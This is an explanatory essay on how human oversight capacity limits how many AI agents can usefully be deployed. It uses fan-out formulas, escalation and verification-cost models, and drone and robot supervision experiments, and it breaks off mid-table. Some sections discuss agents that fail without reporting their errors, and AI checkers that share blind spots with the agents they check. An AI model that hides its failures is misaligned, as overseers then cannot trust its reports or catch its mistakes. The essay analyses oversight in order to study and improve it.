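# How human oversight limits the number of AI agents an organization can use

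## Why more AI agents may not mean more useful work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and can act through software tools or machines. A coding agent reads a company's software, writes a change, runs the tests and submits the result. Other agents answer customers, search the scientific literature or steer drones. Unlike an employee, an agent can run in many instances at once. Each instance doing a job is an AI worker copy, and an organization with spare computing power can start another almost immediately. People still set the goals, check the results and are responsible for what goes wrong. An organization's oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI work that its available people can direct and check in a given time. It is an open question whether that bandwidth or the supply of chips determines how much useful work the copies do.

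It bears on the dispute over export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced AI chips from China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) contains a clear statement of the case for chips. RAND, an American policy research organization, compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and holds that the number an economy can deploy depends directly on its computing capacity, or compute. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could therefore field proportionally more AI employees, in fields from drug discovery to AI research itself. (A chart in the same commentary puts the American share of capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, which is nearer six to one.)

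Others in the debate reason similarly. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and it listed the capacity to run more capable agents as one benefit. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink that advantage to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let the Chinese company DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, an AI company that favours tight controls, also treats compute as necessary for both serving users and training models.

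The US government has kept tightening the rules. In November 2026, it restricted remote access to chips because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

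### From chips to useful work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, worked through the conversion from chips to workers for a single company. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from an estimated 480,000 chips (in units of Nvidia's H100) that OpenAI had available for running models. From the calculations those chips can do in a day, and the calculations its GPT-5 model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word), Epoch AI arrived at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. The workforce is then a division:

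worker copies = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's daily work

The uncertain part of this estimate is how many tokens equal a day of human work. If one GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought, and a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day's work takes about 240,000 tokens and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. If the conversion is based on the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks with known human completion times, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the workforce falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the methods and estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

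So the number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run is not fixed, even before accounting for human oversight. It also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute could run the leader's current AI workforce in less than a year, though the leader would also have advanced by then. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, partly because compute is scarce in China.

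The division leaves out human direction, which enters at three points. Before the work starts, someone must choose a task and describe it. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) locates the difficulty at this stage, because an organization can add any number of AI workers instantly but must find each one a meaningful job that complements the rest. During the work, an agent may hand a decision or problem to a person, which is called escalation. Afterwards, someone must check that the result is right, and the time and money this takes are the verification cost. Checking is harder with agents than with ordinary software because, as *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out, a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. A small mistake can then spread through several connected systems.

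Suppose one AI copy's daily output takes *h* hours of human time to direct and check, and an organization's people have *H* hours a day for this work. The organization can then direct and check at most *H/h* copies, even if its chips could run more. Robotics researchers have a formula for the number one supervisor can handle, which they call fan-out. If *h* were fifteen minutes, Epoch AI's 7 million copies would require 1.75 million hours of attention a day, the full working day of about 219,000 people. Ten times the chips would require 2.2 million people. The fifteen minutes is only an illustration, but almost any plausible figure above zero makes the number of competent supervisors matter at national scale. That would make it harder to infer a tenfold workforce from a tenfold lead in chips, and China has about four times as many people as the United States to draw supervisors from.

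A defender of the chip argument could make two replies. First, spare chips can let each copy work longer on a problem or run other AI systems that check its output, and either might reduce *h*. Second, RAND's commentary refers to deploying *and integrating* AI at scale, so its claim can be read as being about the upper limit that chips impose. The claim is sound on that reading, but how close anyone can get to the limit remains an open question.

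### Four limits on the human side

The most familiar limit is attention, meaning the hours people have to instruct agents and check their work. OpenAI found that most of its engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions with its coding agent, Codex, at a time. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity dropped. Similarly, when a military operator is responsible for several drones and two need a decision in the same minute, one has to wait.

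Hiring more supervisors relieves a shortage of attention but does much less for trust, the willingness to act on work that nobody has checked. An office manager may let an agent send routine invoices unread but still insist on reading every contract. A commander who has watched a drone swarm perform well in exercises may still refuse to send it on a real mission without an operator for each aircraft. Anthropic estimates that a government could field a new AI capability for swarms within weeks of its appearance. Commanders could take much longer to trust it.

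Accountability concerns who answers for the result. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, reporting on an argument in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes a flawed decision by an office agent for which the developer, the business unit, the IT department or the risk managers might each be responsible. The proposed remedy is an "agent manager" who sets the agent's performance measures and audits its decisions. Naming a manager settles who is responsible, but it also gives that person a reason to limit the number of agents. Even a very reliable agent can occasionally fail, and each additional one adds to the manager's risk of having to answer for a failure. An officer who must answer for a strike on the wrong building has the same reason to limit the number of systems in use.

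Rules can also limit how much work agents complete by requiring a person to make each decision. Suppose an insurer requires an employee to sign every refused claim. If reading and signing take two minutes, one employee can issue 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, however good the agent that prepared them is. Rules of engagement that require an officer to authorize each strike have the same effect on a force with more drones than authorizing officers. Such requirements may come from law, a contract or the organization's own policy.

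Removing one limit on the use of agents often exposes another. OpenAI built a system, Symphony, that gives each task on a planning board its own agent, so engineers no longer have to manage several sessions at once. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck*, merged pull requests (software changes that a team has accepted) then rose sixfold on some internal teams within three weeks. The figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't measure how valuable the changes were, but it does suggest that the limit of three to five sessions came from one way of working. Someone still has to judge the changes, though, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

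### Levels of decision authority

How much oversight bandwidth each copy uses depends on its decision authority, the right to act without first getting someone's approval. A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve an action before the system takes it, and a "human on the loop" if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the user's role, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent does the work. An approver is contacted only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. These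 roles do not exactly match the usual ladder of controls. In particular, the level 4 "approver" oversees a fairly independent agent and does not approve each action.

| Decision authority | What the agent may do alone | Nearest user role | What takes up human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Make suggestions and drafts | Operator | Every action |
| Approval of selected actions | Everything outside an agreed list | Approver | Flagged actions and blockages |
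| Monitoring with a veto | Everything, until a person steps in | Collaborator or consultant; an observer has only the off-switch | Watching the work |
| Review afterwards | Finish the task | Observer who reads the log | Reading results |
| No review | Finish the task and move on | Observer who does not look | Nothing, until a failure comes to light |

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run freely on a simple task. So *h* in the earlier calculation is partly a choice. An organization can lower it right away by moving its agents down the table, but this raises the chance that an error gets through. The added risk is not always large. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that human involvement may make the result worse when the material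 is too complex for the user to follow. Approval can also become a formality if disengaged users sign off on actions with less care, and the organization then spends staff time on reviews that provide little check.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, or from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Step-by-step approval also becomes impractical as work gets more complex and harder to judge.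 In Anthropic's wider customer traffic, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

### Three meanings of "limit"

People who say that oversight limits AI agents may mean one of three things. The first is that it caps the number of agents an organization can run. This is strictly true only where some step must wait for a person, as under the insurer's signing rule. If no step has to wait, the organization can run as many copies as its chips allow.

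The need for human verification may limit the value of each copy of an AI agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute grows, and the cost of verifying the result, which doesn't fall as fast because verification takes human time. In this model, output can grow exponentially while people's capacity to verify it limits the value they get from it. Firms still deploy work beyond that limit without verifying it, which is rational because each firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. Chips would therefore not sit idle in such an economy, and a rising number of agents would be weak evidence of more useful work.

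The model's weak point is its assumption that machines cannot take over the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check, which creates false confidence. That seems right when the checker and the system are closely related, but less obviously so when they fail in different ways, or for work such as mathematical proof, where software can check each step mechanically.

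Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, quantifies the same constraint. If people must still do a share *s* of the original work at their old pace, the whole project can go at most 1/*s* times as fast as before. If human review makes up a tenth of the original work, the project can go at most ten times as fast, however many agents do the rest. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, the human share of the original work would have to fall to 1% or 0.1%, respectively.

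Human oversight can also limit how fast an organization adds agents. Epoch AI observes that the number of AI chips can double in a year while the human population cannot, so it expects rapid growth if AI fully replaces workers. But if each copy needs some supervision, the same difference in growth rates would slow adoption. New copies can start immediately, but in Anthropic's data users' trust in agents grew over hundreds of sessions, and expert reviewers take years to train. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the practice that future reviewers learn from, so the supply of reviewers could shrink. Anthropic sees signs of a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. In a single year of data, such a lag is easy to mistake for a permanent limit.

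### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows if an AI agent needs fifteen minutes of human attention a day, and to explain why a firm might release work it has not checked, but not to determine how much attention an agent actually needs. They can come closer with experiments, by giving volunteers two, four or eight machines to supervise, holding everything else constant and measuring how performance changes. But volunteers in a simulator face no lawsuit or court martial, so experiments are far more informative about attention than about accountability.

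Records of working systems involve real stakes, but they tend to come from companies with something to sell, and logs capture only part of the oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that its data cover only its own models, that Claude classified the data, and that people may later review the work of an agent that appears to act alone, without Anthropic being able to see it. A log of approvals also doesn't show whether anyone read what they approved. Surveys can measure things that logs miss, such as whether managers feel able to answer for an agent's work, but respondents may misjudge their own hours and vigilance.

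Legal texts establish who must decide and who is liable, but not whether that person has enough time to decide well. Incident reports are often the best source on how an error got past the people in charge, but they rarely show how often the same arrangement worked. They also miss most silent failures, which are errors that an agent does not report and that look like success, because people don't investigate failures they haven't noticed.

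## What theory says about one supervisor's capacity

Theories of supervision differ mainly in what they count as the supervisor's work. Roboticists count the minutes a person spends with each machine, while economists count the problems that reach a manager or the cost of verifying a result. Estimates of how many agents one person can supervise range from a handful to several hundred, largely because the theories differ on whether anyone has to review work that an agent reports as finished.

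### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents or robots one person can direct at once without performance dropping by a set amount. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) illustrates the idea with a simple robot that travels in the compass direction its user gives it and stops when it reaches a tree or a rock. After each instruction, the user can turn to something else, but the robot becomes less effective the longer the user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user must then spend getting it to work properly again.

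One full cycle of work lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the person is busy only during the interaction time. Each robot therefore takes up a share of the person's day equal to interaction time divided by the whole cycle. If all the robots need the same share, and the person can go from one to the next without a gap, the number that fills the day is the inverse of that share:

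fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A coding agent that works acceptably for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 7. In the earlier example, where each copy needs 15 minutes of attention in an eight-hour day, the fan-out is 32.

Building agents that can work alone for longer may not raise fan-out, as Olsen and Goodrich explain, because those agents may also take more effort to instruct. A robot that reasons from a formal logical description of its surroundings might run unattended for a long time, but writing the description could take so much effort that the robot needs more human attention overall. The office equivalent is an agent that can work all day from a specification that takes half a day to write.

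A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but it gets no more done. Conversely, speeding up an AI agent shortens its neglect time. If a new model finishes the 30-minute task in 15 minutes and the result still takes 5 minutes to check, fan-out falls from 7 to 4, but the supervisor still gets through 12 tasks an hour. Fan-out therefore measures how many copies a person can keep busy rather than how much work gets done.

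Neglect time also depends partly on the user. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people step in sooner when they don't trust a robot, and also step in when they see a problem it has not detected, such as a dead end ahead. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time in the equation with the robot's activity time.

Interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots. The user has to choose which robot to help, work out what situation it is in, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. Working out the situation also takes longer, because people can hold only so much in memory. Olsen and Goodrich thought this step was probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out, regardless of what the robots can do.

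Even a little time spent choosing which agent to attend to can greatly reduce fan-out. Suppose each interaction takes 5 minutes plus 15 seconds for every agent the supervisor has to scan before choosing. For agents that run for 30 minutes, fan-out drops from 7 to a little under 6. For agents that run for eight hours, it drops from 97 to about 36. Software can make the choice instead, but it may choose badly. For example, if it ranks robots by lack of progress, it will keep sending the supervisor back to a robot with a broken wheel that the supervisor should abandon.

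The formula also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of independent robots, but can grow faster when the robots must coordinate. If two vehicles are pushing the corners of a box, for example, the operator must switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. But when the operator commands a group as a unit, effort need not grow with the number of robots. In a 2021 field experiment with their system, one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles by giving high-level commands to the swarm. A swarm under one instruction is closer to one agent than to 174 in the attention it requires. A company could similarly give one instruction to a hundred copies of an agent that searches documents, though it would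 still need some way to check what they found.

### When several agents need help at once

Crandall (2009) considered neglect time and interaction time valuable measures but not rich enough on their own. One thing they leave out is the time an agent spends waiting when another needs help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this to the formula:

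fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

If an agent runs for 30 minutes, needs 8 minutes of attention and waits 4 minutes for it, fan-out is 3.5. Without the wait, it would be 4.75.

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another agent, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. They count a third wait, while the supervisor works out what to do, as part of interaction time rather than waiting time. Better scheduling can shorten the queue for the supervisor's attention, but not the delay before the supervisor notices a problem.

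Cummings and Mitchell tested how much difference waiting makes by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting when the workload was low and 72% when it was high. Including waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The 36% figure came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested how to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but they show that automating the actions does not necessarily eliminate waiting.

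Queues get long well before a supervisor runs out of time. Engineers have a standard model for one repairer who looks after several machines, and it also applies to agents. Suppose five agents each run for an average of 30 minutes and then need an average of 8 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random. The supervisor is busy for 82% of the day, but an agent that needs attention still waits almost 11 minutes on average, and only about three of the five agents are working at any moment.

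Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To keep a supervisor's workload at that level, an organization has to multiply the simple fan-out by 0.7, which reduces it from 4.75 agents to about 3.3.

The revised formula is hard to extrapolate because the time an agent spends in a queue depends on how many other agents there are. Waits measured with four drones don't show how long waits would be with eight. Cummings and Mitchell present their equation as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could actually control.

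How much waiting matters depends on the work. A drone that circles near an air-defence site while its operator is busy may be lost. A coding agent that has finished a task uses almost no computing power while it waits for review. An office can therefore start more copies of the agent than its supervisors can attend to, so that there is always finished work to review. The queue still delays results, but the simple formula is a better guide for such work than it is for drones. Problems that supervisors don't notice are a concern in both settings. In a recent drone simulation by Xu, Garcia and colleagues (*FleetScape*, 2026), six professional pilots stayed aware of fleets of five to ten drones but relied more on reacting to exceptions in larger fleets.

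### When checking grows with the work

So far, interaction time has not depended on how long an agent runs. That seems right for a robot that needs a new compass direction, but an AI agent that works for eight hours usually produces more to check than one that works for thirty minutes. Suppose each check takes 5 minutes to get started plus an illustrative 10% of the time the agent ran.

| Length of run | Fan-out if a check always takes 5 minutes | Length of check at 5 minutes plus 10% | Fan-out at 5 minutes plus 10% |
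|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 8 minutes | 4.75 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 17 minutes | 8.1 |
| 8 hours | 97 | 53 minutes | 10.1 |
| 40 hours | 481 | 245 minutes | 10.8 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 11 |

If checking an agent's work takes a fixed amount of time, fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) keeps rising as agents become able to work for longer, but if checking time grows in proportion to the length of the run, fan-out approaches a limit of 11, because each hour of agent work requires at least six minutes of human work. The length of time agents can run has been increasing very fast, but in the second case, increases beyond a few hours do little to raise fan-out.

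If checking took 5% of the run time instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise to 21. For an eight-hour run, that change would raise fan-out from 10 to about 17.6, while halving the 5-minute start would add less than half an agent. For a 30-minute run, halving the start would help more, raising fan-out from 4.75 to about 6.5, while halving the percentage would raise it only to 5.6.

The percentage probably varies a lot between kinds of work. It may be close to zero where automated tests settle nearly every question, in which case the table's fixed-check column applies. It could also rise with the length of the run, if the reviewer has to trace how each early decision affected later ones. Suppose this tracing adds a thousandth of the square of the run time to the check, with both times in minutes. Fan-out then peaks at about 5 for runs of a little over an hour and falls to 2.7 for an eight-hour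 run. An organization in that position would do better to stop its agents more often.

This ceiling is a form of Amdahl's law. In the example, the supervisor's share of each agent's cycle approaches one eleventh as runs get longer, and the ceiling is the inverse of that share, 11.

But there is a difference between giving eleven agents separate jobs and splitting one job among them. With separate jobs, the supervisor can check one agent's work while the other ten are running, so eleven agents get close to eleven times the output of one. If they share a single project, and the human part has to happen before or after the agents' part, all the agents stand idle while the person works. Amdahl's full formula covers this case:

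speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

where *s* is again the share of the original work left to people and *N* is the number of agents. With *s* at one eleventh, 11 agents make the project 5.8 times as fast and 100 agents make it 10 times as fast. A company with thousands of unrelated insurance claims can therefore use its agents more fully than one with a single urgent engineering project.

Catalini and colleagues make a related argument about whole economies. They draw on work by Jones and Tonetti (2026) on "weak links", which are steps in production that nothing else can substitute for. They argue that if AI did 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would still hold back growth. Under Amdahl's law, however, a human share of 1% allows a hundredfold speed-up, so output could still grow greatly even if oversight were the binding limit.

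### Escalation and silent failures

In the fan-out formula, the supervisor attends to every agent in turn. Most human managers instead wait for their staff to bring them problems.

The economist Luis Garicano modelled such a firm in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers in the model meet problems as they produce, solve the ones they know how to solve and pass the others on. Learning is costly, and so is helping, because a manager has to spend time on each question that comes up. Garicano derived the best arrangement from these costs. Workers learn to deal with common problems, specialists above them deal with rarer ones, and the firm takes the shape of a pyramid. The number of workers one manager can support depends on how often they ask for help:

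agents per supervisor = 1 ÷ (problems per agent per day × share escalated × share of the supervisor's day per problem)

Suppose each agent meets one problem a day, and each problem it escalates takes a tenth of a supervisor's day. One supervisor can then support 50 agents if they escalate 20% of their problems, or 200 if they escalate 5%.

This is much more encouraging than the fan-out calculations, especially for AI agents, because an improvement to an AI model reaches every copy at once, whereas a firm has to teach each new employee separately. Reducing the share of problems that agents escalate could therefore take little effort relative to the number of agents that benefit. A supervisor could also support more agents if each problem took less time to resolve. If the agent prepared a clear summary that halved that time, one supervisor could support twice as many agents, even if the agents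 themselves were no more competent.

But the model assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem, and an AI agent may not. If an agent can fail without reporting it, a supervisor who wants to catch every error must check all the finished work. If each check takes as long as solving an escalated problem, the supervisor can check ten problems a day and so supervise ten agents.

Suppose 200 agents escalate 5% of their problems and get another 5% wrong without reporting it. The 10 problems they escalate fill their supervisor's day, so she has no time to look for the 10 errors that go out with the finished work. If she spot-checked one finished job in ten, she could support only about 69 agents and would catch only about a tenth of the unreported errors. Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm an error does, so it might be acceptable for product descriptions but not for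 drug doses.

A supervisor's capacity also depends on whether checking is as slow as solving. If checking a finished job took only a tenth as long as solving an escalated problem, the same supervisor could check everything the 69 agents produced. So how reliably agents recognize their own failures, and how quickly a person can recognize the ones they miss, matter more than the agents' overall success rate. An agent that is right 95% of the time and reports the other 5% takes much less time to supervise than one that is right 98% of the time and reports none of its failures.

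### The price of checking

An organization doesn't have to check everything, of course, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* deals with when it will choose not to. Catalini and colleagues, who compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result, define the second as

cost to verify = wage of the checker × feedback time ÷ experience of the checker

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is right. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but nobody may know for years whether an investment was wise. The fan-out formula counts an hour spent reading an investment memo as one hour. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which the checker could turn out to be wrong and have to answer for it, so long-term decisions are hard to verify even when there is little to read. Their measure combines limits on attention and accountability,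 so it is hard to compare with minutes in a supervisor's day.

An agent takes over a task when it is cheaper than a human worker. A person verifies the result when the cost of checking it is within the organization's budget for checking. The verifiable share consists of tasks that meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks where an agent is cheap but checking costs too much.

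Suppose there are 100 kinds of task. Agents are cheaper than people at 40 of them, and people can check 30 of those 40. In the model's simplest version, doubling computing power also doubles the number of tasks at which agents are cheaper, to 80. If people can check 45 of these, the number of verifiable tasks rises by half, but the number of unverified ones rises from 10 to 35. The added computing power therefore increases both the amount of useful work and the proportion of work that nobody has checked.

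A firm may still use that work, since others bear part of the risk. Suppose a check costs $50 and an unchecked job has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of damage. The expected damage is $200, so the check is worthwhile for society. But a firm that would bear only a tenth of the damage has an expected loss of $20, so it saves money by skipping the check. It would start to check once it had to bear a quarter. Catalini and colleagues derive a general version of this result, in which each firm's checking also produces tools and knowledge that help other firms, and a firm that bears only part of the harm checks less than would be best for everyone. They therefore favour liability rules and insurance requirements that make firms bear more of the cost.

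The same reasoning explains why firms would turn to AI checkers. In the model, an AI check gets cheaper as computing power grows, until it costs less than a human check at any wage. Work that was too expensive to verify then appears to be verified, even if the checker shares the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its work wrong and an AI checker generally misses one error in ten. If the checker misses this agent's errors at the same rate, 0.5% of the work is wrong and undetected. If shared blind spots make it miss half of them, the figure is 2.5%. A manager who had tested the checker only on other kinds of errors would expect 0.5%.

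Which of these conclusions follow from the mathematics, and which did Catalini and colleagues put in at the start?

| Claim | Status in the model | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become cheaper than people at every task as computing power grows | Derived, in one step | An assumed cost to automate that falls towards zero for every task |
| The verifiable share can't exceed what people can afford to check | Derived | The definition of the verifiable share |
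| Automation reduces the stock of experienced checkers | Derived | Assumptions that experience comes from doing the work and that agents displace this work; enough simulated practice would prevent the loss |
| Firms check too little | Derived | Firms bear only part of the harm, and each firm's checking benefits others |
| Agents drift from what people intend when checking falls behind | Assumed | An equation for the rate of drift |
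| AI checkers make the drift much worse | Assumed | A penalty for shared errors that is set far above 1 |

The last row matters most for the limit on agents. A penalty of 1 would mean AI checkers are as good as human ones, and a lower penalty would mean they are better. Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty is above 1, so their model shows what follows if human verification remains the bottleneck but can't show that it will. Experiments on AI checkers would have to measure the actual penalty.

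The effect of checkers' experience on the cost of verification also depends on the assumptions. In the core model, more experienced checkers make verification cheaper because they need less time. Catalini and colleagues also consider the case in which wages rise faster than experience, which makes verification more expensive as experience increases. Training more experts would presumably hold their wages down, but the model does not determine wages, and its fuller treatment of the market for checkers is still a sketch.

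### Could AI do the supervising?

The discussion above assumes that the supervisor is a person. In a substantial body of economic theory, the supervisor need not be a person, or is a person who supervises only in name.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from effective control over decisions. A manager who can overrule her subordinate has formal authority, but she has real authority only if she knows enough to use that right. If she doesn't, and their interests are close enough, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has real authority.

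Spreading a supervisor across more agents has this effect. Suppose she needs 24 minutes to form her own view of a task, which allows her 20 tasks in an eight-hour day. With 20 agents that each submit one proposal a day, she makes every decision herself. With 100 agents, she makes 20 of the decisions and approves the other 80 proposals on trust, though she signs all 100. If the agents' proposals match what she would have chosen 98% of the time, she approves one or two a day that she would have rejected. She can supervise any number of agents if supervision requires only her signature.

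Aghion and Tirole also saw a benefit in such loss of control. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good ideas, so a manager with too little time to interfere can get more initiative from her staff. It would be odd to assume without evidence that AI agents respond the same way, since their effort depends on how developers train them and how much computing power they get, but a manager who interferes less with them still saves time.

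Catalini and colleagues cite work by Athey and coauthors (2020) in which workers put less effort into gathering information when an AI system has formal authority over most decisions. An organization may therefore do better to leave decisions with people, even if the AI predicts more accurately. It may even choose not to make the AI more reliable, because people stay alert only if their judgment still counts.

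*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to a firm like Garicano's, where workers do routine tasks and "solvers" help with the exceptions. The agents can fill either role, and computing power determines how many there are. If the AI knows about as much as a human worker, it takes over routine work and people move into solving exceptional problems, which resembles the usual picture of humans supervising agents. If it knows as much as a human solver, it takes over the solving and people move towards routine work. In the model, total output is higher when AI is autonomous than when it can only assist people, but the least knowledgeable people do better with AI that only assists.

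An AI solver that handled some of the escalated problems would let one supervisor support many more agents. Suppose agents escalate 5% of their problems and the solver handles four fifths of those. Only 1% of problems then reach the human supervisor, who can support 1,000 agents. If the solver handled every escalated problem, the number of agents would depend only on chips.

This is the best theoretical case against a lasting human limit, and it doesn't require AI to be infallible. But it relies on Garicano's assumption that a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help. An AI solver never sees the errors that agents fail to report unless someone also assigns it to check finished work, and then the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues become a problem again. The models also leave out the need for a person who can be sued or dismissed and any rule that requires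 a human signature. They make it plausible that AI will relieve the shortage of attention and expertise, but we can learn much less from them about trust and accountability.

### A national sum

These theories imply that the number of agents people can direct in a country is either the number of copies its chips can run or its number of supervisors multiplied by their fan-out, whichever is smaller. Suppose a country has a million supervisors and chips for 50 million copies. At a fan-out of 10, people can direct 10 million agents, and the chips for the other 40 million copies don't add to that number. Chips become the limit only when fan-out reaches 50.

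Now suppose a rival also has a million supervisors, but chips for only 10 million copies. At a fan-out of 10, the two countries direct equal numbers of agents despite the leader's five-to-one advantage in chips. At a fan-out of 30, the leader directs three times as many, and at 50, five times as many. Supervision methods that raise the fan-out above 10 would therefore help only the leader, unless the rival also obtained more chips.

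All these numbers are illustrative. The sum also leaves out agents that work unsupervised, which firms may well choose to deploy, and it treats the number of supervisors as fixed, although a country could train more.

A more serious objection, already raised in defense of the chip argument, is that spare computing power doesn't have to go into running more copies. The leader could instead give each of its 10 million agents five times as much. This is unlikely to make each result five times as valuable, since the easiest improvements come first, but it might also reduce the time people spend on checking. If checking fell from 10% of run time to 5%, the maximum fan-out would rise from 11 to 21, and the leader could direct roughly twice as many agents with the same people.

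Chips and human oversight would then be partial substitutes, so a lead in chips would help even a country short of supervisors. How much it helped would depend on the kind of work. It could help a lot in software, where extra computing power can run more tests, but it would do little for the insurer whose employee must spend two minutes on each refused claim, however carefully the agent prepared it.

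## Experiments on people supervising machines

The value of a lead in chips depends on whether one person can direct ten agents or fifty, and researchers can't work out the number from theory alone. They have tried to measure it for more than twenty years, mostly with robots and drones, and their results range from fewer than two machines per person to 174. Most of these experiments count how many machines a person can keep busy. Separate experiments test whether the person notices a machine's mistakes, and their results are more discouraging.

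### How many machines people managed

In 2004, Olsen and Wood tested fan-out on a simulated search task in which users gave destinations to robots with one of three levels of autonomy. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes the result as a plateau at about eight robots, with diminishing returns beyond that. Olsen and Wood suspected that the plateau would vary greatly between tasks.

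A search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014) produced much lower fan-outs. Nineteen students each worked with one simulated humanoid robot, which had 20 minutes to count the casualties in the rooms of a damaged office building. The students saw only what the robot's cameras showed and had to solve visual puzzles at the same time. After each action, the robot beeped and gave the student ten seconds to choose the next one. If the student didn't answer, the robot either continued with its own plan or waited, depending on which group the student was in. The calculated fan-out was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without, which means the robot took up roughly 43% and 60% of the students' time.

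Nobody in this experiment supervised two robots, and the simple fan-out formula leaves out the time it takes to switch between them, so the figures are probably too high for beginners. They could still be too low for experienced operators, because students overrode fewer of the planning robot's choices as the session went on, until time began to run out and they stepped in again. Human direction also didn't always help, since students who directed the robot without a plan got no more rooms searched than the planning robot did on its own.

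In Xu and colleagues' *FleetScape* simulation, six pilots each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. In each run, the pilot had seven minutes to inspect five city buildings with 532 inspection points. The drones flew their routes, avoided each other and returned to base by themselves. The pilot wore a headset that showed a miniature model of the site, dealt with lost GPS signals and collision warnings, and could redraw a drone's route or fly one drone by hand. The researchers paused each run three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was going on.

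| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
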